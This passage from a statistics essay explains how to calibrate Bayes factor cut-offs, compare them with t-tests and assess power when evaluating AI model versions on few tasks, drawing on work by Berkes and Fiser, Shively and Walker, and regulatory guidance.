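For the eight tasks, this gives 8.76. The approximation implicitly uses a normal prior that carries as much information as a single observation, which here means $\sigma=1$. The exact Bayes factor for that prior is 4.94, so the approximation overstates the evidence by 77%. With 100 tasks and the same $t$, the approximation would give 6.5 and the exact value would be 6.2.

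In Faulkenberry's simulations, the BIC and a default Bayes factor supported the same hypothesis in at least 92.7% of data sets, but the results he reports are for 50 observations in each of six groups. Kass and Raftery consider even a more accurate approximation than the BIC "worrisome" when there are fewer than five observations per parameter. The alternative hypothesis in a paired comparison has two parameters, a mean and a standard deviation, so eight tasks provide only four observations per parameter. Since the exact formula fits in one spreadsheet cell, an evaluator with few tasks has no reason to use the BIC for continuous scores.

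### Labels for the strength of evidence

Kass and Raftery describe a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 as "not worth more than a bare mention", 3 to 20 as positive evidence, 20 to 150 as strong and above 150 as very strong. Jeffreys calls evidence strong at 10 and decisive above 100. The value of 4.94 is positive on Kass and Raftery's scale and substantial on Jeffreys's. Raftery (1996) prefers the 3, 20 and 150 boundaries because reasonable changes of prior rarely move a result across more than one of them, but often move it across two of Jeffreys's.

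Neither scale gives a Type I error rate. Kass and Raftery call such categories "a rough descriptive statement about standards of evidence" and note that a criminal court might want odds of 1,000 to 1. With normal differences and $\sigma=1$, when the two systems perform equally well, a Bayes factor of at least 3 occurs in 4% of comparisons with eight tasks and in about 0.9% with a hundred.

The labels usually describe the evidence as weaker than a significance test would suggest. In *Statistical Evidence in Experimental Psychology*, Wetzels, Matzke and colleagues (2011) computed Bayes factors for 855 t-tests from 252 articles in two psychology journals, using the Cauchy prior with scale 1. P-values and Bayes factors almost always agreed on which hypothesis the data supported better, but they differed on how strongly. Of the results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, 70% had a Bayes factor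 between 1 and 3, which Wetzels and colleagues call "anecdotal". One experiment with ten people in each group had a p-value of 0.051 and a large observed effect of 0.93 standard deviations, but a Bayes factor of only 1.56.

Wetzels and colleagues conclude that the 0.05 threshold is too lenient. The 70% figure depends on their prior, but choosing a better width would not turn results near the threshold into strong evidence. With eight tasks and a p-value of exactly 0.05, no normal prior centred on zero gives a Bayes factor above 2.6. In large samples the limit is about 2.1. Reading a p-value of 0.05 as odds of 19 to 1 in favour of a difference therefore greatly overstates the evidence. For a given sample size, the Bayes factor orders their data sets exactly as the p-value does, so the survey does not show that the Bayes factor is the better test. It helps readers interpret a significant result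 but does not compare the tests' power.

### Small differences

*The Default Bayesian Test is Prejudiced Against Small Effects* (Simonsohn 2015) objects that, with the default prior, the test in effect compares a difference of zero with a "biggish" one. Simonsohn simulated studies in which the t-test had 50% power, using larger samples for smaller effects. The Bayes factor favoured the null by at least 3 to 1 in about 5% of studies when the true effect was 0.64 standard deviations, and about five times as often when it was 0.28. He also cites a Facebook experiment in which showing users pictures of friends who had voted raised turnout by 0.39%. The p-value was 0.02, but the default Bayes factor favoured no effect by 35 to 1.

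*All about that "bias, bias, bias" (it's no trouble)* (2015), a reply by one of Rouder's co-authors on the 2009 paper, says that a small effect is slight evidence for the null in small samples but becomes evidence for the alternative as the sample grows. The closed form shows this pattern when the observed mean difference stays at 0.2 standard deviations, such as a 10-point gain when the differences have a standard deviation of 50 points. With $\sigma=1$, the Bayes factor is 0.39 for 8 tasks, 0.32 for 25, 0.71 for 100, 3.6 for 200 and 127 for 400. This prior puts most of its weight on effects larger than 0.2, so the observed difference fits the null better until the sample is large enough to distinguish 0.2 from zero.

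The reply is right that the behaviour reflects a correct comparison of two stated hypotheses. But an evaluator with 25 tasks and a Bayes factor of 0.32 could still mislead a safety team by reporting that the data support "no difference" by 3 to 1. That ratio is relative to the range of differences in the prior, and a difference of 10 points may be enough to matter. With $\sigma=0.2$, the same 25 tasks give a Bayes factor of 0.91, which correctly shows that they can hardly distinguish a 10-point gain from none. An evaluator who cares about small changes should therefore choose a prior of that width before seeing the scores, and state it wherever the Bayes factor appears.

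## Setting the cut-off to hold the false-alarm rate

The eight paired differences in the example gave a Bayes factor of 4.94. An evaluator who wants a 5% Type I error rate must compare this with a cut-off that the Bayes factor would exceed in only 5% of comparisons between versions that do not differ. The cut-off depends on the number of tasks, the prior and the model of the scores.

### A cut-off that is always safe

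For any true Bayes factor, a cut-off of 1/α keeps the Type I error rate at or below α. With α = 0.05 the cut-off is 20. The proof takes two steps. Let $f_1(y)$ and $f_0(y)$ be the probability densities of the data $y$ under the alternative and the null, each averaged over its prior, so that $BF_{10}=f_1/f_0$. If the null is true, the average Bayes factor over many repetitions is

$$E_0[BF_{10}]=\int \frac{f_1(y)}{f_0(y)}\,f_0(y)\,\mathrm dy=\int f_1(y)\,\mathrm dy=1,$$

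because a probability density integrates to 1. The statistician I. J. Good credited this identity to Alan Turing, his colleague in wartime codebreaking. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 cannot often be large. If it reached 20 in more than one repetition in twenty, those repetitions alone would push the average above 1. Markov's inequality states this in general:

$$P_0\big(BF_{10}\ge 1/\alpha\big)\le \alpha\,E_0[BF_{10}]=\alpha.$$

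The bound needs no simulation and holds for every sample size, and a version of it holds under repeated looks at the data. It requires the evaluator to fix the prior before seeing the scores, and the null model to describe the scores correctly. The standard deviation of the differences is a nuisance parameter, but it does not affect the distribution of $t$ under the null, so the bound for the closed-form Bayes factor holds for every standard deviation. In other problems, such as comparing two pass rates whose shared value under the null is unknown, the bound holds on average over the null's prior but can fail at a pass rate that the prior treats as improbable.

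However, a cut-off of 20 is usually far too strict. Markov's inequality is exact only for a Bayes factor that always equals either 0 or 1/α, and real Bayes factors take many other values. With eight tasks and $\sigma=1$, the Bayes factor exceeds 20 only if $|t|$ exceeds 4.25, which happens in 0.4% of comparisons between equal versions. With a hundred tasks, the rate is about 0.1%. The strict cut-off also misses more real differences. If the true mean difference equals one standard deviation of the per-task differences, a t-test at the 5% level detects it from eight tasks 68% of the time, while a Bayes factor with a cut-off of 20 detects it 20% of the time. With four tasks or fewer, this Bayes factor cannot reach 20, whatever the results.

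### Converting the t-test's cut-off

Where the Bayes factor rises with $|t|$, the evaluator can find the exact cut-off by putting the t-test's critical value into the formula for the Bayes factor. For eight pairs the critical value at α = 0.05 is 2.365, so $t^2/\nu$ = 0.799 and, with $\sigma=1$,

$$c=\frac{1}{\sqrt 9}\left(\frac{1.799}{1.089}\right)^4\approx 2.48.$$

The same substitution works for the Cauchy prior, except that one numerical integral replaces the closed form. The next table shows the example with several cut-offs.

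| Basis of the cut-off | Cut-off | Type I error rate, 8 tasks | Verdict on BF10 = 4.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data favour a difference at all | 1 | 15% | Difference |
| Conversion from the t-test | 2.48 | 5% | Difference |
| Jeffreys's "substantial" | 3 | 4% | Difference |
| Jeffreys's "strong" | 10 | 0.9% | No difference declared |
| Universal bound | 20 | 0.4% | No difference declared |

So the same eight scores support an announcement under the exact 5% cut-off but fall well short under the universal one, although both cut-offs keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

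The exact cut-off falls as the number of tasks grows. With $\sigma=1$ it is 2.98 for five tasks, 2.48 for eight, 1.56 for twenty, 0.97 for fifty and 0.69 for a hundred. This happens because the standard error shrinks while the prior keeps its width, so more of the alternative's probability is on differences that the data rule out, which lowers the Bayes factor at a p-value of 0.05.

Borrowing a cut-off from someone else's work is risky because the false-alarm rate it gives depends on the number of tasks. Makalic and Schmidt (2022), in *Introduction to Minimum Message Length Inference*, report that a common Bayes factor for the two-sample t-test has a Type I error rate of about 10% if the researcher announces a difference whenever it exceeds 1. They give 1.87 as the cut-off for a rate of 5% but don't specify a sample size. An evaluator who applied 1.87 to eight paired tasks with $\sigma=1$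 would raise false alarms 7% of the time. With a hundred tasks, the rate would be well below 5%.

A shortcut based on large samples has a similar weakness. Pawel and Held (2024), in *Closed-Form Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors*, calculate error rates without simulation by treating the standard deviation as known. The mean difference divided by its standard error, $z$, is then normally distributed. With a normal prior centred on zero, the Bayes factor exceeds $c$ whenever

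$$z^2>\Big(1+\frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\Big)\Big[\ln(1+n\sigma^2)+2\ln c\Big].$$

Setting $z$ to 1.96 and solving for $c$ gives a cut-off of 1.84 for eight tasks. If the evaluator has to estimate the standard deviation from those same eight tasks, this cut-off produces a Type I error rate of 7%. For a hundred tasks, the approximation gives 0.67, close to the exact cut-off of 0.69. Pawel and Held warn that the approximation may be inadequate in small samples. Their method is more useful for planning a large evaluation than for judging a small one.

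### Simulating the null

Many Bayes factors have no simple relation to $t$, for example because the alternative also allows the two versions' scores to have different spreads. In these cases, the evaluator can estimate the cut-off by simulating many data sets under the null. Each simulated data set must have the same number of tasks and the same pairing as the real one, and the evaluator must compute its Bayes factor with the code that will analyse the real scores. The cut-off is the 95th percentile of these Bayes factors.

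The number of repetitions determines how close the test's Type I error rate is likely to be to 5%. With $R$ repetitions, the Type I error rate of the simulated cut-off has a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{0.05\times0.95/R}$, which is 0.007 for 1,000 repetitions and 0.0007 for 100,000. With 1,000, the rate could easily be 4% or 6% instead of the intended 5%. For the eight tasks in the example, the simulated cut-off would typically differ from the exact value of 2.48 by about 0.3 with 1,000 repetitions and by 0.03 with 100,000.

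If each Bayes factor takes a long time to compute, the evaluator can avoid this error by ranking the real result among the simulated ones. Under the null, the real Bayes factor is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 when listed with 999 simulated values. If the evaluator reports a difference only when the real Bayes factor is among the 50 largest, the Type I error rate is exactly 5%, averaged over both the data and the simulation. Simulating more values still helps, because rerunning the simulation is then less likely to reverse the verdict.

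Simulation can also start from a fixed cut-off and estimate its false-alarm rate. Kelter (2020), in *Analysis of Bayesian posterior significance and effect size indices*, generated 10,000 pairs of groups with no difference for each of ten sample sizes, from 10 to 100 per group, and counted how often the default Bayes factor reached 3. He repeated this for three widths of the Cauchy prior. With 10,000 data sets, an estimate near 5% has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. An evaluator who has already promised to use a conventional cut-off can check its false-alarm rate this way.

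The artificial scores have to resemble what two equal versions would really produce. If the Bayes factor depends only on $t$ and the scores are normal, their standard deviation makes no difference, since multiplying every score by ten leaves $t$ unchanged. For other Bayes factors, the evaluator must repeat the simulation for several plausible standard deviations or failure rates and keep the largest cut-off. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) similarly calls for simulations that cover the plausible range of assumptions, including the variance and the background rate of the outcome. For pass/fail results, the evaluator can enumerate every possible pair of counts instead of simulating. If the scores have an unusual distribution, the evaluator can permute the real scores rather than generate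 artificial ones.

Berkes and Fiser estimate each Bayes factor from 1,500 random draws of the unknown means and standard deviations, so two runs on the same scores give slightly different answers. The simulation should use the same number of draws for the artificial scores as the analysis uses for the real ones, which keeps the Type I error rate correct despite this noise. Near the cut-off, though, the result may depend on the draws, so the evaluator should fix the random seed in advance to prevent anyone from rerunning the analysis until the result passes the cut-off.

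### The cut-offs of the m-test

The cut-off for Berkes and Fiser's m-test has to be simulated because the test's statistic, $m$, is the larger of two Bayes factors. In one, the alternative hypothesis gives the groups different means and the same standard deviation. In the other, it lets both differ. For each sample size, Berkes and Fiser simulated 100,000 data sets with no difference between the groups and tabulated the cut-off for α = 0.05. They did the same for two variants with other priors, which they call "informative" and "non-informative". The table compares their results with the exact cut-offs for the closed-form Bayes factor with $\sigma=1$.

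| Scores per group | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m-test | 19.8 | 13.7 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| "Informative" variant | 66.2 | 20.8 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| "Non-informative" variant | 7.7 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Closed form, σ = 1 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

All four tests have a 5% Type I error rate on normal data, but with three scores per group their cut-offs differ by a factor of thirty. A fixed cut-off of 3 would keep the closed-form Bayes factor's false-alarm rate below 5% at every sample size in the table, but it is far too lenient for the m-test. In larger samples, the m-test's cut-off levels off near 7.7 because its priors for the means narrow at the same rate as the standard error. The non-informative variant keeps its priors at a fixed width, and its cut-off continues to fall.

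The figure of 66.2 is more than three times the supposedly universal 20. The main m-test also breaks the bound slightly. With three scores per group, it exceeds 30 in 4% of null data sets, while a true Bayes factor could exceed 30 in at most 3.3%.

Taking the larger of two Bayes factors may be a cause. The average of two Bayes factors against the same null is also a Bayes factor, whose alternative is an equal mixture of the two original alternatives. The larger of the two is at most twice this average, so a cut-off of 40 always holds the false-alarm rate for the maximum. Taking the maximum could therefore explain the main test's 4%, but it cannot explain 66.2.

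The remaining explanation is that the priors depend on the data. In all three versions of the test, Berkes and Fiser centre the alternatives' priors for the two group means on the observed means. The numerator of the ratio is then no longer a probability assigned to the data in advance, so it need not integrate to 1 over all possible data sets, and the proof of the bound fails at its first step.

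Suppose, for example, that the standard deviation is known and the observed mean difference lies $z$ standard errors from zero. With a normal prior that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one standard error, the Bayes factor is $e^{z^2/4}/\sqrt2$, and its average under the null is 1. If the researcher centres the prior on the observed difference instead, the ratio becomes $e^{z^2/2}/\sqrt2$, and its average under the null is infinite. This change raises the ratio from 1.9 to 5.2 at $z=2$, and from 6.7 to 64 at $z=3$.

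The informative variant also sets the width of its priors from the sample's standard errors, and its upper limits for the standard deviations from the observed spread. When three scores fall close together by chance, its priors leave almost no uncertainty about each group's mean and spread, and two narrow distributions placed exactly on the data fit far better than one shared distribution. Berkes and Fiser attribute the high cut-offs to this overfitting. In the main test, the widths depend on the number of scores and the spread of the whole sample, so chance clusters have less influence.

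Simulation corrects the error rate because each artificial data set is also used twice. But $m$ still can't be interpreted as an ordinary Bayes factor. With three scores per group, $m=15$ would be "strong evidence" on Jeffreys's scale, but it is not significant at the 5% level, and multiplying the prior odds by 15 would greatly overstate the evidence for a difference.

### Converting p-values into Bayes factors

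Statisticians also use the word "calibration" for a conversion in the opposite direction, which starts from a p-value and asks how much evidence it can represent. The best-known version comes from a 2001 paper by Thomas Sellke, María Jesús Bayarri and James Berger. If the null is true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If it is false, small p-values are more common, and one simple way to describe this is the density $\xi p^{\xi-1}$ with $\xi$ between 0 and 1. Since the density under the null is 1, this expression is also the Bayes factor for that $\xi$. Choosing the $\xi$ most favourable to the alternative, which is $-1/\ln p$, gives

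$$BF_{10}\le\frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p}\qquad\text{for }p<1/e.$$

For p = 0.05 the limit is 2.46, so an evaluator who began with even odds could put the probability of a difference at most at 71%. For p = 0.01 the limit is 8.0.

The limit applies to alternatives that produce p-values of roughly this form, and Bayes factors from t-tests on small samples can exceed it a little. In the example, the p-value of 0.022 gives a limit of 4.4, but the Bayes factor is 4.94. The limit at p = 0.05 is 2.46, which is close to the calibrated cut-off of 2.48 for eight tasks only by coincidence. The cut-off depends on the prior and the number of tasks, and with the same prior it would be 1.56 for twenty tasks, whereas the limit does not depend on the sample size.

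Converting a p-value does not change which data sets are significant. An evaluator who converts a t-test's p-value and requires the converted value to exceed 2.46 is running the t-test at the 5% level.

### The dispute over mixing the two schools

A Bayesian can object that the Bayes factor loses its meaning when its cut-off is calibrated, even though the formula is unchanged. The Bayes factor is supposed to measure how much the observed scores should change the odds, but a calibrated cut-off also depends on scores that the evaluator might have obtained and did not.

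With few tasks, the two readings usually agree about the direction of the evidence. At the calibrated cut-off of 2.48 for eight tasks, someone who began with even odds would put the probability of a difference at 71%. With a hundred tasks and a cut-off of 0.69, the same person would put it at 41%, yet the result would still count as a difference under the calibrated test. This conflict is called Lindley's paradox. A very wide prior can produce it even in a small sample. With $\sigma=100$, the eight scores in the example have a Bayes factor of only 0.09, but this exceeds the calibrated cut-off of 0.04, so it also counts as a difference.

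I. J. Good defended the mixture for decades and called it the "Bayes/non-Bayes compromise". He treated the Bayes factor as a test statistic and calculated how often it would be at least as large as the observed value under the null. The approach is attractive partly because classical theory often gives little guidance on which statistic to use against a complicated alternative. A Bayes factor supplies a candidate, because the researcher has to say which departures from the null are plausible. Good also proposed adjusting p-values for sample size by multiplying them by $\sqrt{n/100}$, which addresses Lindley's paradox from the classical side. A p-value of 0.05 from 400 observations would then count as 0.10.

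Good's argument is convincing about the choice of a statistic, but it only partly answers the objection. An evaluator who has to promise an organisation that false alarms will be rare can keep that promise with a calibrated Bayes factor, whether or not anyone accepts the prior. But the result is then a classical significance test, and calling it "significant by a Bayesian test" would mislead readers who took that to mean a difference is probable. The evaluator can limit the confusion by reporting the Bayes factor, its prior and the cut-off together. Another option is to announce a difference only if the Bayes factor exceeds both the calibrated cut-off and 3. This rule keeps the Type I error rate at or below 5% and rules out announcing a difference when the evidence favours the null, but it has less power than the t-test in large samples.

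Calibration also does not determine what share of announced differences are false. The FDA draft points out that in a Bayesian framework a "false positive" is conditional on a positive conclusion, whereas the Type I error rate is conditional on a true null. In the eight-task example, the test has a 5% Type I error rate and 68% power to detect a difference of one standard deviation. If half of an organisation's comparisons involve such a difference and the rest involve none, about 7% of its announced differences will be false. If only one comparison in ten does, the share rises to 40%. To calculate this share, an evaluator has to estimate how often versions differ, and that estimate is a prior.

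### What drug regulators accept

Drug regulators have faced the same choice. In its draft published in January 2026, the FDA says that calibrating a Bayesian criterion to the Type I error rate may be appropriate when Bayesian methods are used to run a complex adaptive trial (one that changes course as results arrive), and may be useful with priors that express a lack of information. The usual target is a one-sided rate of 0.025. The FDA expects developers to derive the threshold by algebra in the simplest cases and by simulation in complicated ones, as with the conversion and simulation described above.

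The FDA's criteria use posterior probabilities rather than Bayes factors, typically requiring the probability of a positive treatment effect to exceed some level $c$. For normal scores and vague priors, this probability equals one minus the one-sided p-value, so $c$ = 0.975 gives a one-sided Type I error rate of exactly 2.5%. In the example, the probability that the new version has the higher mean would be 98.9%, which meets this criterion. The Bayes factor gave a probability of only 83% that the versions differ at all. The two probabilities differ because the Bayes factor calculation puts half of the prior probability on a difference of exactly zero, while the vague prior gives that value no special weight.

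The FDA takes a different view of priors that bring in outside data, such as an earlier trial of the same drug. If the prior accurately summarises what is known, the agency allows the developer to interpret the posterior probability directly and to choose a threshold that leaves an acceptably small chance that the drug is ineffective. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reads the agency's central message as a demand that developers justify their designs with explicit success criteria, well-chosen priors and an advance study of how the design performs. An AI evaluator who builds a prior from comparisons of earlier versions is in a similar position. If that prior predicts improvement, a test that holds the Type I error rate at 5% will require less evidence to declare an improvement than a deterioration.

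International rules for adaptive trials lean towards controlling error rates. *Development of the ICH E20 Guideline on Adaptive Designs in Clinical Trials* (Bretz, Rantell and Koch) presents limiting the chances of erroneous conclusions as a principle for both frequentist and Bayesian methods, and describes controlling the Type I error probability as the common approach. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) acknowledges a "lack of clarity" about when Bayesian methods are acceptable in confirmatory trials. The agency asks how to deal with the loss of Type I error control under informative priors and which other error measures might replace it. It plans to publish a draft of the reflection paper in September 2027 and the final version in June 2028.

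## Continuous scores: when the calibrated Bayes factor has more power

With a normal prior centred on zero, the calibrated Bayes factor rejects the null hypothesis in the same cases as the two-sided t-test, so the two tests have the same power.

### Why the prior drops out

Shively and Walker (2013), in *On the Equivalence between Bayesian and Classical Hypothesis Testing*, prove that the tie holds not just for the normal prior but for any prior on the standardised difference $d$ that gives $+d$ and $-d$ equal weight, provided the standard deviation has the usual vague prior. This includes Cauchy priors of every width and symmetric priors that give almost no weight to differences near zero.

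Their proof covers a single sample, such as the per-task differences $D_i$ in a paired comparison. For a given $d$ and standard deviation $\sigma_D$, equal weight on $+d$ and $-d$ makes the likelihood ratio proportional to the hyperbolic cosine of $n\bar D d/\sigma_D$. This function grows as the mean difference $\bar D$ moves away from zero in either direction. After averaging over $d$ and $\sigma_D$, the Bayes factor is a power series with no negative coefficients:

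$$BF_{10}=\sum_{j\ge 0}a_j\left(\frac{\bar D^2}{\sum_i D_i^2}\right)^{j},\qquad \frac{\bar D^2}{\sum_i D_i^2}=\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{t^2}{n-1+t^2}.$$

The fraction on the right increases with $t^2$, and therefore so does the Bayes factor, whatever the prior's shape or width.

For normal scores, the t-test is uniformly most powerful among unbiased tests, as Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Extrapolation of Treatment Effects*. A test is unbiased if it is at least as likely to declare a difference when one exists as when none does. "Uniformly" means that no other unbiased test has more power, whatever the size of the difference or the standard deviation. The two-sample t-test has the same property if the two systems' scores have equal variance. The result holds only among unbiased tests because a one-sided test for improvement has more power than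 the two-sided t-test when the new version is better. That one-sided test is biased because it declares a difference less than 5% of the time when the new version is worse.

A second theorem, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, seems to favour the Bayes factor. It states that if neither hypothesis contains unknown quantities, the most powerful test at a given Type I error rate rejects the null when the likelihood ratio is large. *Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors* (Fowlie, 2021) points out that averaging over a prior turns any hypothesis into one without unknown quantities. The Bayes factor therefore has the highest possible power, averaged over the alternative's prior, among tests with the same Type I error rate, averaged over the null's prior. The prior on the difference can then weight differences by how much the evaluator wants power to detect them, and need not express a belief about how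 likely they are.

The two theorems are compatible. If the weight is symmetric and nothing is known about the variance, the t-test has the best average power. To do better, the evaluator has to use a different weight, add information that the t-test does not use, or test for something other than a difference in means.

The same convergence occurs in tests meant to show that two systems are practically equivalent. In *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests*, Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues recount that a Bayes factor for equivalence had more power than two rival methods at the usual thresholds, but also a higher Type I error rate. Harlan Campbell and Paul Gustafson showed in 2022 that the three methods perform about equally well when calibrated to the same Type I error rate. Linde and colleagues reply that this has little bearing on practice, but the calibrated comparison is the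 relevant one for an evaluator who has promised a 5% error rate.

### The m-test and unequal spread

The m-test outperforms the t-test in simulations. Its null hypothesis is that both systems' scores come from the same normal distribution, and one of its two alternatives lets the standard deviations differ as well as the means.

Berkes and Fiser drew between 3 and 100 scores for each of two groups. The first group had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation between 0.25 and 2. Across 50,000 runs at a 5% Type I error rate, the m-test missed the difference less often than the t-test in the vast majority of cases, by up to 25 percentage points. It missed the difference more often only when the standard deviations were equal, and then by at most 1 percentage point.

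Berkes and Fiser attribute the gain to averaging over unknown means and standard deviations, which they expect to help most in small samples. If that were the reason, averaging should also help when the two standard deviations are equal, since the evaluator is just as uncertain about them. But that is the only case where the m-test gains nothing, as the optimality of the t-test implies.

A better explanation is that the m-test counts unequal spread as a difference. Suppose 50 safety scores from each version both average 70, but the old version's scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the new version's 2.5. The following calculation is a derivation from the test's definitions, not a result that Berkes and Fiser report. For $n$ scores per group with equal means and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the logarithm of the ratio between the best fit with two standard deviations and the best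 fit with one is

$$n\ln\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{2s_1s_2}=50\,\ln 2.125\approx 38.$$

The m-test's prior caps each group's standard deviation at that of all the scores combined, which is 7.3 here. This cap prevents the alternative from fitting the old version's scores perfectly and lowers the figure to about 31. Averaging over the priors removes roughly another 5. The resulting Bayes factor is well over a billion, against a cut-off of 7.8. With ten scores per version and the same means and standard deviations, the Bayes factor is roughly 20 and the cut-off is 10.2, so the m-test would again find a difference. A t-test on either data set would give $t=0$.

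A difference in spread alone can also account for gains as large as those Berkes and Fiser found. With five scores per group, means of 0 and 1, and standard deviations of 1 and 0.25, the t-test detects the difference in means about 50% of the time. The classical F-test for unequal variances, which ignores the means, rejects its own null hypothesis 68% of the time. This higher rate doesn't make the F-test a better test of means, because the two tests have different null hypotheses. The m-test's null hypothesis includes the F-test's null hypothesis of equal variances.

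Berkes and Fiser also tried Welch's test, which, unlike the t-test, does not assume equal variances. It missed slightly more differences than the t-test because, with equal group sizes, both tests compute the same value of $t$ but Welch's test compares it with a higher cut-off. Neither test treats unequal spread as evidence of a difference between the groups. Some statistical software runs an F-test first to choose between the two, but Berkes and Fiser cite evidence that this raises the Type I error rate and ultimately reduces power.

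If the evaluator has promised to test average safety, a 5% Type I error rate for the m-test is not enough, because that rate applies to versions with identical score distributions. When the means are equal and the spreads are as unequal as in the example with 50 scores, the m-test will declare a difference nearly every time. The result would also be little help in judging whether the change is good or bad. In that example, the new version is more consistent, which most safety teams would welcome.

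Sometimes, though, any change is worth detecting. A developer who compresses a model to run on cheaper hardware may need to know whether it still behaves as before, and a change in spread would matter even if the average stayed the same. It would also matter to an evaluator who worries about rare, very low scores. The m-test suits these cases because it loses so little power when only the means differ. Berkes and Fiser cite an older rank-based test for differences in location and spread that also beat the t-test when the variances were very different. In samples of 25 with equal variances and means one standard deviation apart, however, that test's power was 8 percentage points lower than the t-test's. An evaluator who finds a difference with the m-test should report that the score distributions differ and show the means and standard deviations separately.

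The m-test also treats the two sets of scores as independent samples, so an evaluator who ran both versions on the same tasks would have to ignore the pairing to use it. At a correlation of 0.53, the median in the benchmark comparisons cited earlier, ignoring the pairing is equivalent to discarding more than half of the tasks.

### Knowing the variance

The t-test estimates the standard deviation from the data, which reduces its power when the sample is small. If the evaluator already knew the standard deviation, the cut-off with three scores per version would fall from 2.78 to 1.96, and the power to detect a difference of 1.5 standard deviations between the true means would rise from 29% to 45%. With eight paired tasks and a difference of one standard deviation, power would rise from 68% to 81%. The evaluator can use this knowledge in a Bayes factor through an informative prior on the standard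 deviation, or in a classical test by putting the known value in the denominator.

The advantage shrinks quickly as the sample grows. With ten scores per version and a true difference equal to the same number of standard errors as in the three-score example, the t-test has a power of 0.41, compared with 0.45 for a test that uses the true standard deviation.

The test performs poorly if the evaluator assumes a standard deviation that is too small or too large. If the true value is 25% larger than assumed, the nominal 5% test raises false alarms 12% of the time, and if it is twice as large, 33% of the time. If the true value is half the assumed one, false alarms almost disappear, but the test loses much of its power. With three scores per version, it would detect a difference of 1.5 assumed standard deviations 40% of the time, while the t-test, which adapts to the smaller spread, would detect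 it 78% of the time.

An evaluator could raise the cut-off to allow for some error in the assumed standard deviation. In the three-score example, allowing for a true standard deviation 22% above the assumed one is enough to bring the power down to the t-test's 0.29. Shively and Walker conclude that, in general, using informative priors for nuisance parameters gives a test with uniformly lower power than the classical one. This makes sense if the Type I error rate must hold whatever the true standard deviation is, since the cut-off must then cover values that the prior treats as improbable.

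In practice, an evaluator would have an estimate of the standard deviation and not its exact value. Berkes and Fiser cite two methods from gene-expression research, where experiments may have only one to three samples per group, that combine the t-test with variance estimates from related experiments. The simplest form of the idea is a weighted average,

$$\tilde s^2=\frac{\nu_0 s_0^2+\nu s^2}{\nu_0+\nu},$$

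where $s^2$ is the current variance estimate with $\nu$ degrees of freedom and $s_0^2$ is the earlier one with $\nu_0$. If the true variance is the same in both, the resulting $t$ has $\nu_0+\nu$ degrees of freedom. Eleven scores from an earlier version would supply ten extra degrees of freedom. With three scores per current version, this lowers the cut-off from 2.78 to 2.14 and raises the power from 0.29 to 0.40, most of the way to the 0.45 of a known standard deviation. Since the evaluator can do this with an ordinary t-test, the gain comes from the additional data.

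The 5% error rate of this pooled test is an average over possible sets of earlier scores, but each evaluator has only one set. If the eleven scores had a standard deviation 30% below the true one, every comparison that used that estimate, even over a year, would have a Type I error rate of about 10%.

Whether the variance carries over depends on the design. The spread of one system's scores on a fixed type of task may stay fairly stable from version to version, but the spread of paired differences depends on how much the two versions disagree. A minor update may differ from its predecessor on few tasks, and a newly trained model on many, so a variance estimated from the first comparison could be far too small for the second.

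### Knowing the direction

If the evaluator has good reason to test only for improvement, the alternative's prior can exclude negative differences. In the eight-task example, this raises the power to detect an improvement of one standard deviation from 68% to 81.5%. A one-sided t-test at the 5% level is the same test, so it has the same power. Every positive value of $d$ becomes more probable relative to zero as $t$ increases, so any Bayes factor built only from positive values also increases with $t$, and calibrating it is equivalent to setting a cut-off on $t$. Shively and Walker prove the corresponding result for a known variance, where the one-sided test is the most powerful of all tests at its level, including biased ones.

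A prior can also favour one direction without excluding the other. As described above, Gonen and colleagues suggest centring the prior for a clinical trial on the difference that the trial was designed to detect, with a 10% probability that the true difference has the opposite sign. In a sample large enough to treat the standard deviation as known, calibrating the resulting Bayes factor to a 5% Type I error rate gives unequal cut-offs. A result counts as an improvement when the mean difference is more than 1.67 standard errors above zero, and as a deterioration when it is more than 2.84 standard errors below. When there is no true difference, the test therefore gives a false improvement about 4.8% of the time and a false deterioration about 0.2% of the time.

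For an improvement of the planned size, power rises from the two-sided test's 80% to 87%, but for a deterioration of the same size it falls to 49%. This is the best possible test by the measure in Fowlie's theorem, because average power under that prior counts improvements much more heavily. A safety evaluator would probably not choose those weights deliberately. An evaluator who does want an unequal split can state it directly and run a t-test with two cut-offs, as in Lakens's proposal to divide α unequally. A safety team can question a split of 0.048 and 0.002 much more easily than a prior mean and a prior standard deviation.

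### Results from earlier versions

A developer that has compared many pairs of versions has a record of how large the differences usually are, and often of how well the old version performs. A Bayesian can turn this record into a prior for the next comparison. Medical statisticians call this "borrowing" and have studied it closely, because trials in children or in rare diseases have as little data as many safety evaluations.

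Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, prove that borrowing from earlier results cannot add power under strict control of the Type I error rate if a uniformly most powerful test exists. The earlier results are fixed numbers by the time of the new comparison, so any rule that combines them with the current scores depends only on the current scores. If the rule's Type I error rate is at most α, it is an ordinary level-α test of those scores, and the uniformly most powerful test at that level has at least as much power by definition.

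The argument also covers "dynamic" methods, which use less of the earlier information when it conflicts with the current data. The amount they use depends only on $d_1$ and the fixed $d_0$, so the whole procedure is still a test of $d_1$.

For two-sided comparisons, a uniformly most powerful test usually does not exist, but a uniformly most powerful unbiased test often does. When one does, borrowing either raises the Type I error rate or makes the test biased. The prior that favoured improvement gave a biased test, which gained power in one direction and lost it in the other.

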